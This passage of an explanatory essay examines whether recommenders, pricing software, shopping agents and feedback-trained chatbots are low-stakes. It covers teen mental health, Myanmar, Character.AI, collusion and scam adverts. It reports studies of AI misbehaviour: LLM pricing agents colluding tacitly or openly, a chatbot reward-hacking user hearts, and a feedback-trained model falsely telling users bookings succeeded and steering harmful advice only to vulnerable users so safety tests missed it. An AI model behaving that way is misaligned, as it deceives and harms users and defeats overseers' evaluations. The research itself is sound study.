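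The researchers fitted an economic model to these responses and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The exact figure depends on the economic model, but it is the closest thing to a measurement of the impulsive scrolling in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

In a 2023 working paper, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found a different reason people might use an app that makes them worse off. They asked US college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram.

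| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user wants to leave while others stay | $59 | $47 |
| What a user would pay for everyone, themselves included, to leave | $28 | $10 |
| What a non-user would pay for others to leave | $67 | $39 |

The first row shows that students value these apps by the usual economic measure, but the second suggests that many would prefer a world without them. The researchers call this a collective trap, since each student is on TikTok largely because the others are.

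Collective traps weaken the case for retention as a metric. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user who returns must be getting at least something from the visit, but in a collective trap, a return may show only that using the app is better than being the one person left out. An A/B test can't detect the trap either, since both groups live among people who use the app. The dollar amounts may not apply to older adults, who probably lose less by missing out, and few people have practice putting a dollar value on a world without Instagram.

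### The dispute over teenagers

In a 2024 report, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the research it reviewed did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. The committee saw potential for both harm and benefit, and called for better research.

Other reviews have had similar findings. In surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. Christopher Ferguson's 2024 review of 27 experiments found an average effect that was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

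An explained variation of 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. The effects of leaving Facebook or Instagram were roughly similar in size, though the two measures aren't equivalent. Researchers often seem to disagree more about whether effects of this size matter than about the size itself.

None of these averages can rule out rare, severe harm. If a platform caused one extra case of serious self-harm per 10,000 users each year, it would cause 10,000 extra cases a year among 100 million users. In a six-week experiment with 35,000 people, we would expect only 0.4 extra cases, even if everyone stayed on the platform.

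### Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. In 2018, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Myanmar called an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative. It described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where most users regarded Facebook as the internet. It also called the company's response slow and ineffective.

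Most of that criticism concerns Facebook hosting harmful posts. Officers, officials and nationalist monks posted material that dehumanized the Rohingya, and Facebook showed it to their followers. When the company finally removed the army's commander-in-chief and others in August 2018, their pages and accounts had almost 12 million followers. Facebook later removed more pages that the military had disguised as entertainment and beauty pages. A chronological feed would also have shown these posts to followers. The UN mission did not measure how far posts had led to violence, but it called for an independent examination of this. It also regretted that Facebook couldn't provide country-level figures on hate speech.

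*The Social Atrocity*, a 2022 Amnesty International report, concluded that Facebook's algorithms had actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya in Myanmar and that Meta had substantially contributed to the abuses against them. The most direct evidence is an internal document about a video of Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk whom Facebook had already banned. More than 70% of the video's views came from Facebook suggesting it to people who had just watched something else. But the document dates from 2020, three years after the massacres. It shows that Facebook's recommendations could spread such material, but the share of views they produced in 2017 is unknown. Facebook didn't start giving more weight to comments and reshares until 2018, so that change can't explain the violence of the previous year.

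In November 2018, Meta agreed with consultants it had hired that it hadn't done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence. In its public reply to Amnesty in 2022, Meta supported holding the army accountable and described its later safety work, but did not concede that its algorithms had promoted the hatred.

This division of blame may matter less for the strict definition than for Meta's liability. According to a 2018 Reuters investigation, the company had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts in early 2015. Running the service in Myanmar under those conditions was one decision, or at most a few, and the worst case included contributing to mass killing, which retraining cannot reverse.

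### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. This section includes it, though it is not a recommender, because its maker sold it as entertainment. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes court papers in which the company calls itself an AI "entertainment platform".

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) describes a breakdown before his death that was closely tied to a romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother and other families sued the company, which settled several of these lawsuits early in 2026 without a verdict on whether its chatbots had caused a death. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), state attorneys general alleged in October that the company marketed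 its product as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". No court had ruled on that allegation at the time.

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The company also cited high costs, so the lawsuits alone don't explain the bankruptcy. The service is likely to survive. A buyer bid over $32 million for the platform at auction, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and Disney won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. Forty-two attorneys general had tried to block a sale because of the children's chat histories. They put the number of minors' accounts at 2.1 million.

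Statistics can't settle whether the chatbots caused deaths. At the 2021 suicide rate for Americans aged 14 to 18, about 9 per 100,000, roughly 190 out of 2.1 million teenagers would die by suicide each year even if the product had no effect. Nobody could detect a few extra deaths, or a few prevented, in that total. The conversations are better evidence. The company had them on its servers from the start, so it had a chance to notice danger much sooner than a company whose feed records only clicks and watch time.

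### What courts and regulators have decided

Lawsuit claims and settlements are not findings. As of early December 2026, the main cases over addictive design and harm to young people stand as follows.

| Case | Current position | Ruling on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, first test trial | $6 million verdict against Meta and Google; both have appealed | Yes, for one young woman |
| Los Angeles, second test trial | Meta and Snap settled during jury selection | None |
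| New Mexico against Meta | $375 million in penalties and a further $567 million | Yes, from a jury and a judge |
| Other US states against Meta | Settlement of about $17 billion | None |
| European Commission against TikTok and Meta | Preliminary findings under the Digital Services Act | None that is final |

In March, the jury in the first Los Angeles trial held Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming the mental health of a woman who says she became addicted to their platforms as a child. The judge has since refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. In the second case, two teenagers blamed Snapchat's design for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Snap settled with both teenagers, so no jury will decide their claims.

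Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects that experts reject the science behind the verdicts. It also accuses the plaintiffs' lawyers of presenting editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects to get around Section 230, the US law that generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. The scientific objection is stronger against claims about a whole generation than against a verdict about one person, because social media could have injured one teenager even if it doesn't harm the average one. But a jury's decision about her is also poor evidence of how many other teenagers have been harmed.

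New Mexico's case against Meta covered more than feeds. The state argued that the company had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that the jury found thousands of violations. In August, the judge added the $567 million, mandatory warnings and a limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, for users under 18. Meta disagrees with the verdict.

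Meta's $17 billion settlement with states later that month ended a federal trial in its second week. Meta agreed to cap children's daily use, stop notifications during school hours and limit features such as "like" counts, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). The sum equals about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue. Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak.

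The European cases could change the design of feeds for adults as well. The Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, and could fine it up to $12 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*. The law caps fines at 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, and Stokel-Walker notes that this cap would also apply to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In its November statement about "rabbit holes" on TikTok, the Commission faults both the company's assessment of the risk and its efforts to reduce it.

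### How long did the corrections take?

The strict definition also requires fast correction. In these cases, the warnings came from outsiders or leaks, and the response took one to five years.

| Harm | Early public or outside warning | Later response |
|---|---|---|
| Hatred in Myanmar | 2013, researchers warn Facebook executives | August 2018, Facebook bans army leaders |
| Instagram and teenagers | 2021, newspapers publish internal research | September 2024, Meta introduces restricted teen accounts; August 2026, settlement |
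| Minors on Character.AI | October 2024, lawsuit over Setzer's death | November 2025, the company ends open-ended chats for minors |

TikTok is a more complicated case because it acted early. In December 2021, it announced that it was testing ways to avoid showing people too many similar videos about subjects such as sadness or dieting. Two years later, Amnesty found that the feed could still draw children who watched mental health videos into streams of depressive and suicidal content. The Commission's preliminary findings closely echo that research, according to *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026). If the Commission is right, the harm has continued through five years of retraining by a company that knew about it. TikTok would presumably answer that its feed has improved a great deal in that time, and there is no final decision yet.

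Ordinary retraining was unlikely to correct any of these harms, because a teenager who watches one more sad video or writes one more message to a chatbot adds to engagement. The corrections came when journalists, researchers, parents and prosecutors supplied information that the reward signal lacked.

These cases are a biased sample, since a harm that a company notices and fixes within a week rarely reaches a court. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable version of ChatGPT within days. Companies can correct a fault quickly when users complain as soon as they see it, but they are much less likely to do so when users enjoy the product or when the people it harms aren't its users.

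## Is shopping safer than entertainment?

A purchase is better evidence of what someone wants than a click on a video, because the buyer gives up money that could have gone to something else, while the viewer gives up a few seconds. A purchase is also easier to undo than an evening of scrolling. Shoes that don't fit go back within a week or two, and the shop has a reason to learn from the return because handling it is expensive. Buyers can warn one another in reviews, and a shop that keeps recommending bad products should lose customers to its rivals.

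Under the strict definition, these are real advantages. Most goods are cheap, which keeps ρ small, and customers can return them, which keeps the latency short. Revenue also seems to be a better proxy than watch time for what customers want. But a shop can raise its profit either by recommending better goods or by charging more for the same ones, and its interest in higher prices directly opposes its customers' interests. The argument also assumes that rivals compete, sellers are honest, goods do no permanent damage and people do their own shopping.

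### How prices can rise without an agreement

Suppose two shops sell similar goods and set their prices once a week. Each earns 10 a week if both charge the competitive price, and 15 if both charge a high price. If one shop undercuts the other's high price, it earns 18 that week, but the other shop then drops to the competitive price, and both earn 10 a week from then on.

Whether undercutting pays depends on δ (delta), the weight a shop gives to next week's profit relative to this week's. Keeping the high price forever is worth 15 + 15δ + 15δ² + …, which equals 15/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 18 + 10δ/(1 − δ). The high price therefore holds if

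15 ≥ 18(1 − δ) + 10δ, which means δ ≥ 3/8

| Weight on next week (δ) | Value of keeping the high price | Value of undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 | 21.3 |
| 0.375 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 28 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 208 |

Each shop only has to expect the other to respond to a price cut, so the two never have to contact each other. Economists call this tacit collusion. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) explains that it is legal in most countries because competition authorities look for an explicit agreement.

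Software makes tacit collusion easier. If the second shop took two weeks to notice the price cut, the first would earn 18 twice, and the high price would hold only if δ were at least √(3/8), or about 0.61. Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes removes that delay. Frequent price changes also bring δ closer to 1, because few businesses value a profit much less if it arrives an hour later.

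The example assumes that both shops already understand all this. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would discover it by trial and error. Two simulated sellers used Q-learning, the method that learned to polarize simulated users in Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment. Each program could charge 15 prices and remembered only the last pair of prices, so it had 225 possible situations and 3,375 estimates of long-run profit to learn. After each period it revised one of them:

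new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

where α sets the speed of learning. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. They knew nothing about the market and could not communicate.

By the end, their profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its own price in response, and both then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut its price first lost money by doing so. The other program's response is a milder version of the threat in the example.

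Another test makes it unlikely that the high prices were simply a failure to learn. When the researchers lowered δ from 0.95 to 0.35, the extra profit fell from over 80% of the possible gain to 16%, and rounding to the nearest available price could explain most of that 16%. In their market, the never-forgiving strategy from the example stops working when δ falls to about 0.4. Adding competitors reduced the extra profit less, to 64% of the possible gain with three sellers and 56% with four.

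One weakness of this result is that the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle at typical settings, which would take eight years if prices changed every five minutes. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few shops would tolerate a program that spent months charging random prices.

Whether learning programs collude depends heavily on the learning method and the market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard methods in a harsher market, where every customer buys from the cheapest seller. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings that excluded a method called UCB ended near the competitive price. When two UCB programs competed, prices stayed close to the maximum.

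### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in real prices. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Germany makes petrol prices public, which gave the researchers their data and lets the software track every rival's prices.

Nobody published a list of stations that had adopted the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster reactions to rivals. About a fifth of stations showed at least two such changes within four weeks. Stations that adopted the software might have earned higher profits anyway, so the researchers used how widely each station's brand had adopted it, since that depends partly on decisions at headquarters.

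Adoption raised profit margins by about 15% on average, according to Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers. Stations with no local rival gained nothing. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted, and then by almost 40%. Better forecasts of demand can't easily explain this pattern, because they should have helped a local monopolist or a lone adopter too. In markets where every station had adopted, stations also became quicker to match a rival's price cut, but no more likely to match a rise.

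If a station's margin is 8 cents a litre, raising that margin by 40% adds €1.60 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. Few drivers would notice, and those who did could not get a better price from a rival that had bought similar software. The study can't show whether competing stations used the same product. If they did, a supplier that collected data from all of them could have coordinated their prices, and preventing that would require different rules from those for programs that set prices independently.

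### Language models as sellers

Language models can arrive at prices above the competitive level without years of trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products. They told each agent, in everyday language, to maximize long-run profit, and gave it up to 100 periods of price history. The agents did not communicate, but their prices settled above the competitive level within 300 periods.

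In their instructions, the researchers reminded some agents about profit and told others that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Both groups charged high prices, but only the agents reminded about profit came close to a monopolist's profits. The researchers also rewound some runs and replaced an agent's notes to itself with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged more, which is direct evidence that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices. A later version of the study found similar results with GPT-5.2.

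These agents were nearly identical, unlike many real competitors. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less market data than the other | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
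| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

The two-shop example explains the second row. A shop whose δ is below 3/8 will undercut the other, however patient the other is. Keppo and colleagues infer that customers are protected when shops use different algorithms. That protection would weaken if many shops bought the same algorithm from one supplier with the same default settings, as small businesses may well do.

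Bichler and colleagues found that small choices about how to use a model can also determine whether prices stay high. Agents that set a new price every period after seeing their rival's past prices kept prices high, even in the harsher market. Agents that worked from a summary and revised their pricing plan only every 25 periods drifted towards the competitive price when they faced each other. A regulator who tested the model and read its instructions could therefore miss the effect of these choices.

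The sellers in these experiments could not talk, but Andon Labs, which tests AI models by having them run simulated businesses, has also seen models openly agree on prices. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of one simulation. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not initiate price collusion when they competed with Fable 5 in another simulation. In a later test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals but soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

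Retraining a shop's pricing software on profit will not correct a collusive price, because the training rewards the extra profit. The shop's records also do not show the harm, since a customer who pays 15 for something that would cost 12 in a competitive market leaves the same record as any other satisfied customer.

### A different price for each customer

Software can also raise prices for individual customers. Critics call this "surveillance pricing". *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (Schwartz, 2026) describes it as using personal data to offer two people the same product at different prices.

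Suppose a shop buys lamps for 10 each. Ann would pay up to 22 for one, and Ben would pay up to 30. If the shop must charge everyone the same price, it makes the most profit, 24 in total, by charging 22. Ben then gets a lamp for 8 less than he would have paid. If the shop can predict what each of them would pay, it charges Ann 22 and Ben 30. Its profit rises to 32 because the 8 that Ben would have saved goes to the shop.

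Personalized pricing can help some customers, however. If Ann could pay only 12, the best single price for the shop would be 30, and she would go without a lamp. A personal price of 12 would let her buy one without costing Ben anything. This is the usual defence of student discounts. But a shop can learn more from purchases than from clicks, including how much more a customer would have paid. That amount depends partly on urgency, so the same software could charge more to someone whose heating has just broken down.

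American lawmakers have begun to ban surveillance pricing. New Jersey banned it in July 2026 and also froze new electronic shelf labels for a year, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). In June, New York's legislature passed a bill that would make New York the third state with a ban, according to Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk*. Seattle followed in October. In November, New York City's council voted 44 to 5 for a ban with fines of up to $1,000 per violation, according to Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026).

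The city's bill exempts genuine discounts and loyalty rewards. That protects the student discount, but a shop could set a high list price and send each customer a different voucher, which would have nearly the same effect as personalized prices. Whether the bill prevents this will depend on how strictly the city applies its condition that discounts must be "legitimate and transparent". A ban on personalized prices also doesn't prevent tacit collusion, in which everybody pays the same high price.

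### Adverts for things that don't exist

A recommender that chooses adverts can end up recommending scams. Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods, according to internal documents reported by Reuters (Horwitz, 2025). It also estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion adverts with clear signs of fraud every day.

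Meta bans an advertiser only if Meta's software estimates at least a 95% chance of fraud. Suppose these estimates are accurate and the only alternative to a ban is to do nothing. The 95% threshold then makes sense only if wrongly banning one honest advertiser is as bad as leaving 19 fraudulent ones in place. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the company would ban at 50%.

Meta can also charge suspected fraudsters more in its advertising auctions. This makes their adverts less competitive, but Meta earns more from each one that still runs.

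A 2022 document shows that Meta classed scam adverts as a "low severity" problem and regarded them as a bad user experience. This matches the common argument that consumer products are low-stakes, but the documents describe consequences that don't fit it. Users who click on a scam advert are likely to see more of them, because the software treats the click as a sign of interest. The people most easily deceived may therefore receive the most scams, and the fraudsters' adverts will seem well targeted.

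The money is also hard to recover. In one case Horwitz describes, a fraudster took over a Canadian air force recruiter's Facebook account and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme. The recruiter estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account down. A former colleague lost C$40,000, and the scheme defrauded at least four others. Police traced some of the money to Nigerian bank accounts but could not recover it. This scam used a stolen account instead of an advert, but victims of fraudulent adverts can't undo their losses by returning the goods either.

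Meta could reduce the fraud quickly, but doing so conflicted with its revenue objective. Banned adverts had accounted for 19% of its revenue from Chinese advertisers, and in the second half of 2024 a special team cut that share to 9%. The company then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. According to another document, staff vetting advertisers in early 2025 could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of the company's revenue.

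Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, but declined to give a new figure. He also said that the 0.15% was not a hard limit and that the China team was always meant to be temporary. According to Stone, users' reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and Meta had removed more than 134 million scam adverts so far in 2025.

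The fall in reports is evidence of progress if users report scams as readily as before. That is uncertain, because Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudulent messages. The company's targets may be more informative. It planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams and other banned adverts from the estimate that Stone disputes to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027.

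### A recommendation that can be fatal

Families in the United States have sued Amazon over the suicides of relatives who took sodium nitrite they had bought from outside sellers on its website. C.A. Goldberg, the law firm representing the families, has brought ten lawsuits over 28 deaths since February 2022. Particle News' *Washington Supreme Court Says Amazon Must Face Suits* reports that the families also allege that Amazon's site recommended related items.

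Online shops commonly suggest goods that other customers have bought together. The software can do this from purchase records alone, without any information about how customers intend to use the goods. If ordinary households rarely need a product, a few customers with the same intention could determine what the software suggests alongside it. A harmful suggestion would then accurately predict what the next customer might buy.

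A lower court had ruled that the families could not sue for negligence because suicide was an independent act that relieved Amazon of responsibility. The Washington Supreme Court unanimously disagreed on 19 February 2026, Reuters reports in *Amazon can be sued over suicides linked to sodium nitrite, court rules* (2026). According to EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, the court held that Amazon has a duty to take reasonable care to avoid the foreseeable consequences of selling products such as toxic chemicals.

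In March a federal appeals court revived negligence claims in another lawsuit. It rejected Amazon's argument that a seller can be liable only if a product is defective, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Must Litigate Case Over Teen Suicide Substance Sales* (2026). Amazon disputes the Washington ruling. Neither court decided whether Amazon had been negligent or whether a recommendation had contributed to anyone's death. In the Washington cases, a jury must now consider whether the deaths were foreseeable and whether Amazon took enough care.

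Whatever the juries decide, a shop that sells hazardous goods and recommends products automatically can't assume that a wasted purchase is the worst result of a bad recommendation. Returns and reviews don't protect buyers here, because the warning has to come from relatives, doctors or investigators. EPIC argues that Amazon's extensive customer data gives it unusual insight into how people are likely to use a product. If so, Amazon could have noticed the danger sooner than an ordinary shopkeeper.

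A shop can withdraw a product it knows is dangerous, or exclude it from recommendations, with little effect on the rest of its business. That would bring the remaining catalogue closer to the strict definition, but it would not help with dangers that nobody at the company had recognized.

### When software does the shopping

An AI shopping agent takes a request, such as a fitness watch within a certain budget, compares the products on offer and chooses one. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) studies these choices in a mock online shop that researchers built so they could change one feature of a product listing and keep everything else the same.

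The market shares of the same fitness watches and staplers varied with the model doing the shopping. Moving a product on the page could also change whether an agent bought it. To check whether the layout was responsible, researchers gave the agents a plain list of product data without images. Strong position effects remained, and rewording the instructions did not remove them, so agents that buy through a direct data connection will probably have the same bias.

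Sellers can exploit such habits. The researchers asked another AI system to rewrite a product's description using competitors' sales data, and some of its edits brought large gains in market share. The product itself had not changed. (Training a language model specifically to write sales pitches can also make it less truthful.)

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes a simulation based on earlier findings of this kind. Each product gets a score, and the chance that the agent buys it rises with the score. The best position adds up to 1.30, whereas differences in quality and price account for only about 0.15. With two products, the chance of choosing the first is

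1/(1 + e^(−d))

where d is its lead in score. If we put these numbers into the formula, we get:

| First product's advantage | Lead (d) | Chance that the agent buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Better quality and price | 0.15 | 54% |
| Best position | 1.30 | 79% |
| Best position, but worse quality and price | 1.15 | 76% |

A "Top Pick" badge adds another 1.2, almost as much as the best position. The platform controls positions and badges, and sellers control descriptions. In the simulation, a manipulative description works better in a visible position. A seller who has one therefore gains more from paying for a good position, and the seller and the platform can both profit from the agent's bias without discussing it.

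The simulation can't show how large these effects are in a real shop, because it uses numbers chosen to match earlier experiments. Human shoppers also favour the top of the page, but their habits vary. A single model may shop for millions of customers, and its errors would then all favour the same sellers.

The original case for shopping being safer is also weaker when an agent does the buying, because the customer still pays but the purchase shows what the model chose. Customers will still return a watch that doesn't work, but they are unlikely to return a working one that was slightly worse or more expensive than another they never saw. Returns and reviews therefore won't show most of the harm from position bias.

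Developers can at least detect this bias before launch, by shuffling the same list of products and checking whether the agent's choice changes. This test takes hours, not the months or years needed to learn whether a feed has changed someone's opinions. A developer paid by customers would have good reason to run it, but a platform that sells its top positions would have less.

### Which kinds of shopping are low-stakes?

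| Setting | Plausible worst case | Would ordinary retraining correct it? | Low-stakes in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending safe, returnable goods | A wasted purchase | Yes, through returns and lost customers | Yes |
| Setting prices | Lasting overcharges across a market | No, because they raise profit | No |
| Choosing adverts | The loss of someone's savings | Not if the system learns from clicks and revenue | No |
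| Recommending hazardous goods | A death | Not in time | No |
| Buying for people | A bad purchase, or many slightly bad ones | Only the faults that customers notice | Only with limits on what the agent can buy |

The first row probably covers most retail recommendations. In that row, the common view that shopping is safer than entertainment is right, because the true effect of a recommendation usually appears within weeks. Pricing is worse than a feed in one respect, because a feed can sometimes increase engagement by serving its users better, whereas an overcharge moves money directly from the customer to the shop.

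Shopping agents could move into the first row if they bought only safe, returnable goods below a spending limit and their developers kept testing them for position bias. An agent that chooses someone's pension or medicine would not meet the definition, even if it used the same model and checkout.

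## What happens when language models are trained to please customers?

A company can train a chatbot on its customers' reactions, much as it trains a feed on their clicks. A feed can only choose from existing items, but a chatbot writes a new reply for each customer. If customers react well to flattering or false replies, training can teach the chatbot to write more of them.

### How a reaction becomes a reward

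Developers build a chatbot by training a model to predict text and then fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples or rewards. When they use rewards, the model writes several replies to the same message, other software scores them, and training makes replies like the highest-scoring ones more likely. The scores usually come from models that imitate the judgments of paid annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta added the judgments of ordinary users.

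People who use Meta's chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, which they do for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers collected a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a model to estimate the probability that a reply would get one. They used that estimate as a reward signal, combined it with scores for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3), and varied only the weight on hearts. Users then tried the three resulting chatbots in an A/B test, with at least a million messages for each.

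| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies with "bye" in them were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot with the highest weight on hearts learned to end conversations early, and sometimes said goodbye in every reply. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward in a way its designers didn't want.

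The extra goodbyes were easy to spot, but they explain little of the increase in hearts. The share of replies that received a heart rose from 0.1% to 0.128%. If each extra "bye" doubled a reply's chance of a heart, the goodbyes would account for only about 7% of that increase. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone. The number of hearts grew most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

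Meta wanted hearts partly because they correlate with return visits. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. This correlation may not be causal, since friendly people may both leave hearts and come back. Han and colleagues found return visits much harder than hearts to predict from a single reply.

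Companies can also train models on clicks. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025), the objective is the share of viewers who click on a generated advert minus the share who click on the version a person wrote. Meta has also trained a model on the performance of real adverts, and it raised click-through rates in a large A/B test, according to *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A shop could use purchases instead of clicks.

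A missing reaction is harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that records of this kind contain no definite negatives, because someone who never leaves hearts may still have liked a reply. The people who react may also differ from those who don't. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap with the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers. This raised a preference-prediction model's accuracy from 55% to 64%, so it was still wrong about a third of the time.

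Meta's heart model had two more serious faults. It gave low scores to justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. The safety and helpfulness scores had to make up for both.

### A warning from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model might learn if user feedback were its main reward. They started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Other language models played the users. The researchers collected their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, retrained the model on them, and repeated the process.

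In one test, users asked the model to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, and within a few rounds of training the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lies stopped, but the trained model began avoiding the bad news in a less obvious way. It talked users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

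In another test, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or theft. Some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, and their background information included signs that they were gullible or dependent on it. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognize and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

This targeting can raise a model's approval rating. Suppose 2% of users give harmful advice a thumbs-up and sensible advice a thumbs-down, and the rest do the reverse. A model that gives everyone sensible advice has 98% approval, and one that gives everyone harmful advice has 2%. A model that can tell the two groups apart can reach 100% by giving harmful advice only to the 2% who approve of it. The other 98% see nothing wrong, so few people have any reason to complain.

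Standard tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, did not reveal the problem when 2% of users were vulnerable. The test questions didn't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. Adding ordinary safety examples until they made up as much as three quarters of the training data did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on such tests. A developer who relied on those scores could have concluded that the safety training had worked.

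As in the simulations of recommenders that polarize users, the researchers built in the weakness that the model exploited. They acknowledge that most people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, and that one of their other set-ups was unrealistic. But the booking result depends only on users not seeing an error message, which is normal when people delegate a task. The targeting result requires only that a small minority give such feedback and that the model can identify them. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has plenty of information for identifying them, whereas a model trained on paid annotators' ratings usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

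### Competing for simulated customers

A thumbs-up rates one reply on its own, whereas a sales pitch in a market is rewarded for beating other sellers' pitches. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this kind of competition among sellers, political candidates and people posting news on social media. They trained two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

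In the sales task, a model read a real product description from Amazon and wrote two pitches for the product. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty customers with different life stories, who compared the pitches and chose one. El and Zou used 1,024 products for training and another 1,024 for testing. The election task used biographies of congressional candidates, and the social media task used news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

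The researchers compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on whichever of two pitches most customers preferred and discards the other. Text feedback does the same, but also trains the model to predict what each customer thought of both pitches.

GPT-4o then checked the trained models' texts for harmful content. Each percentage in the table is the share of texts containing that harm. The number in brackets is how far the trained model's win rate against the untrained model is above 50%, in percentage points.

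| Task and harm | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+0.08) | 1.27% (+0.52) |
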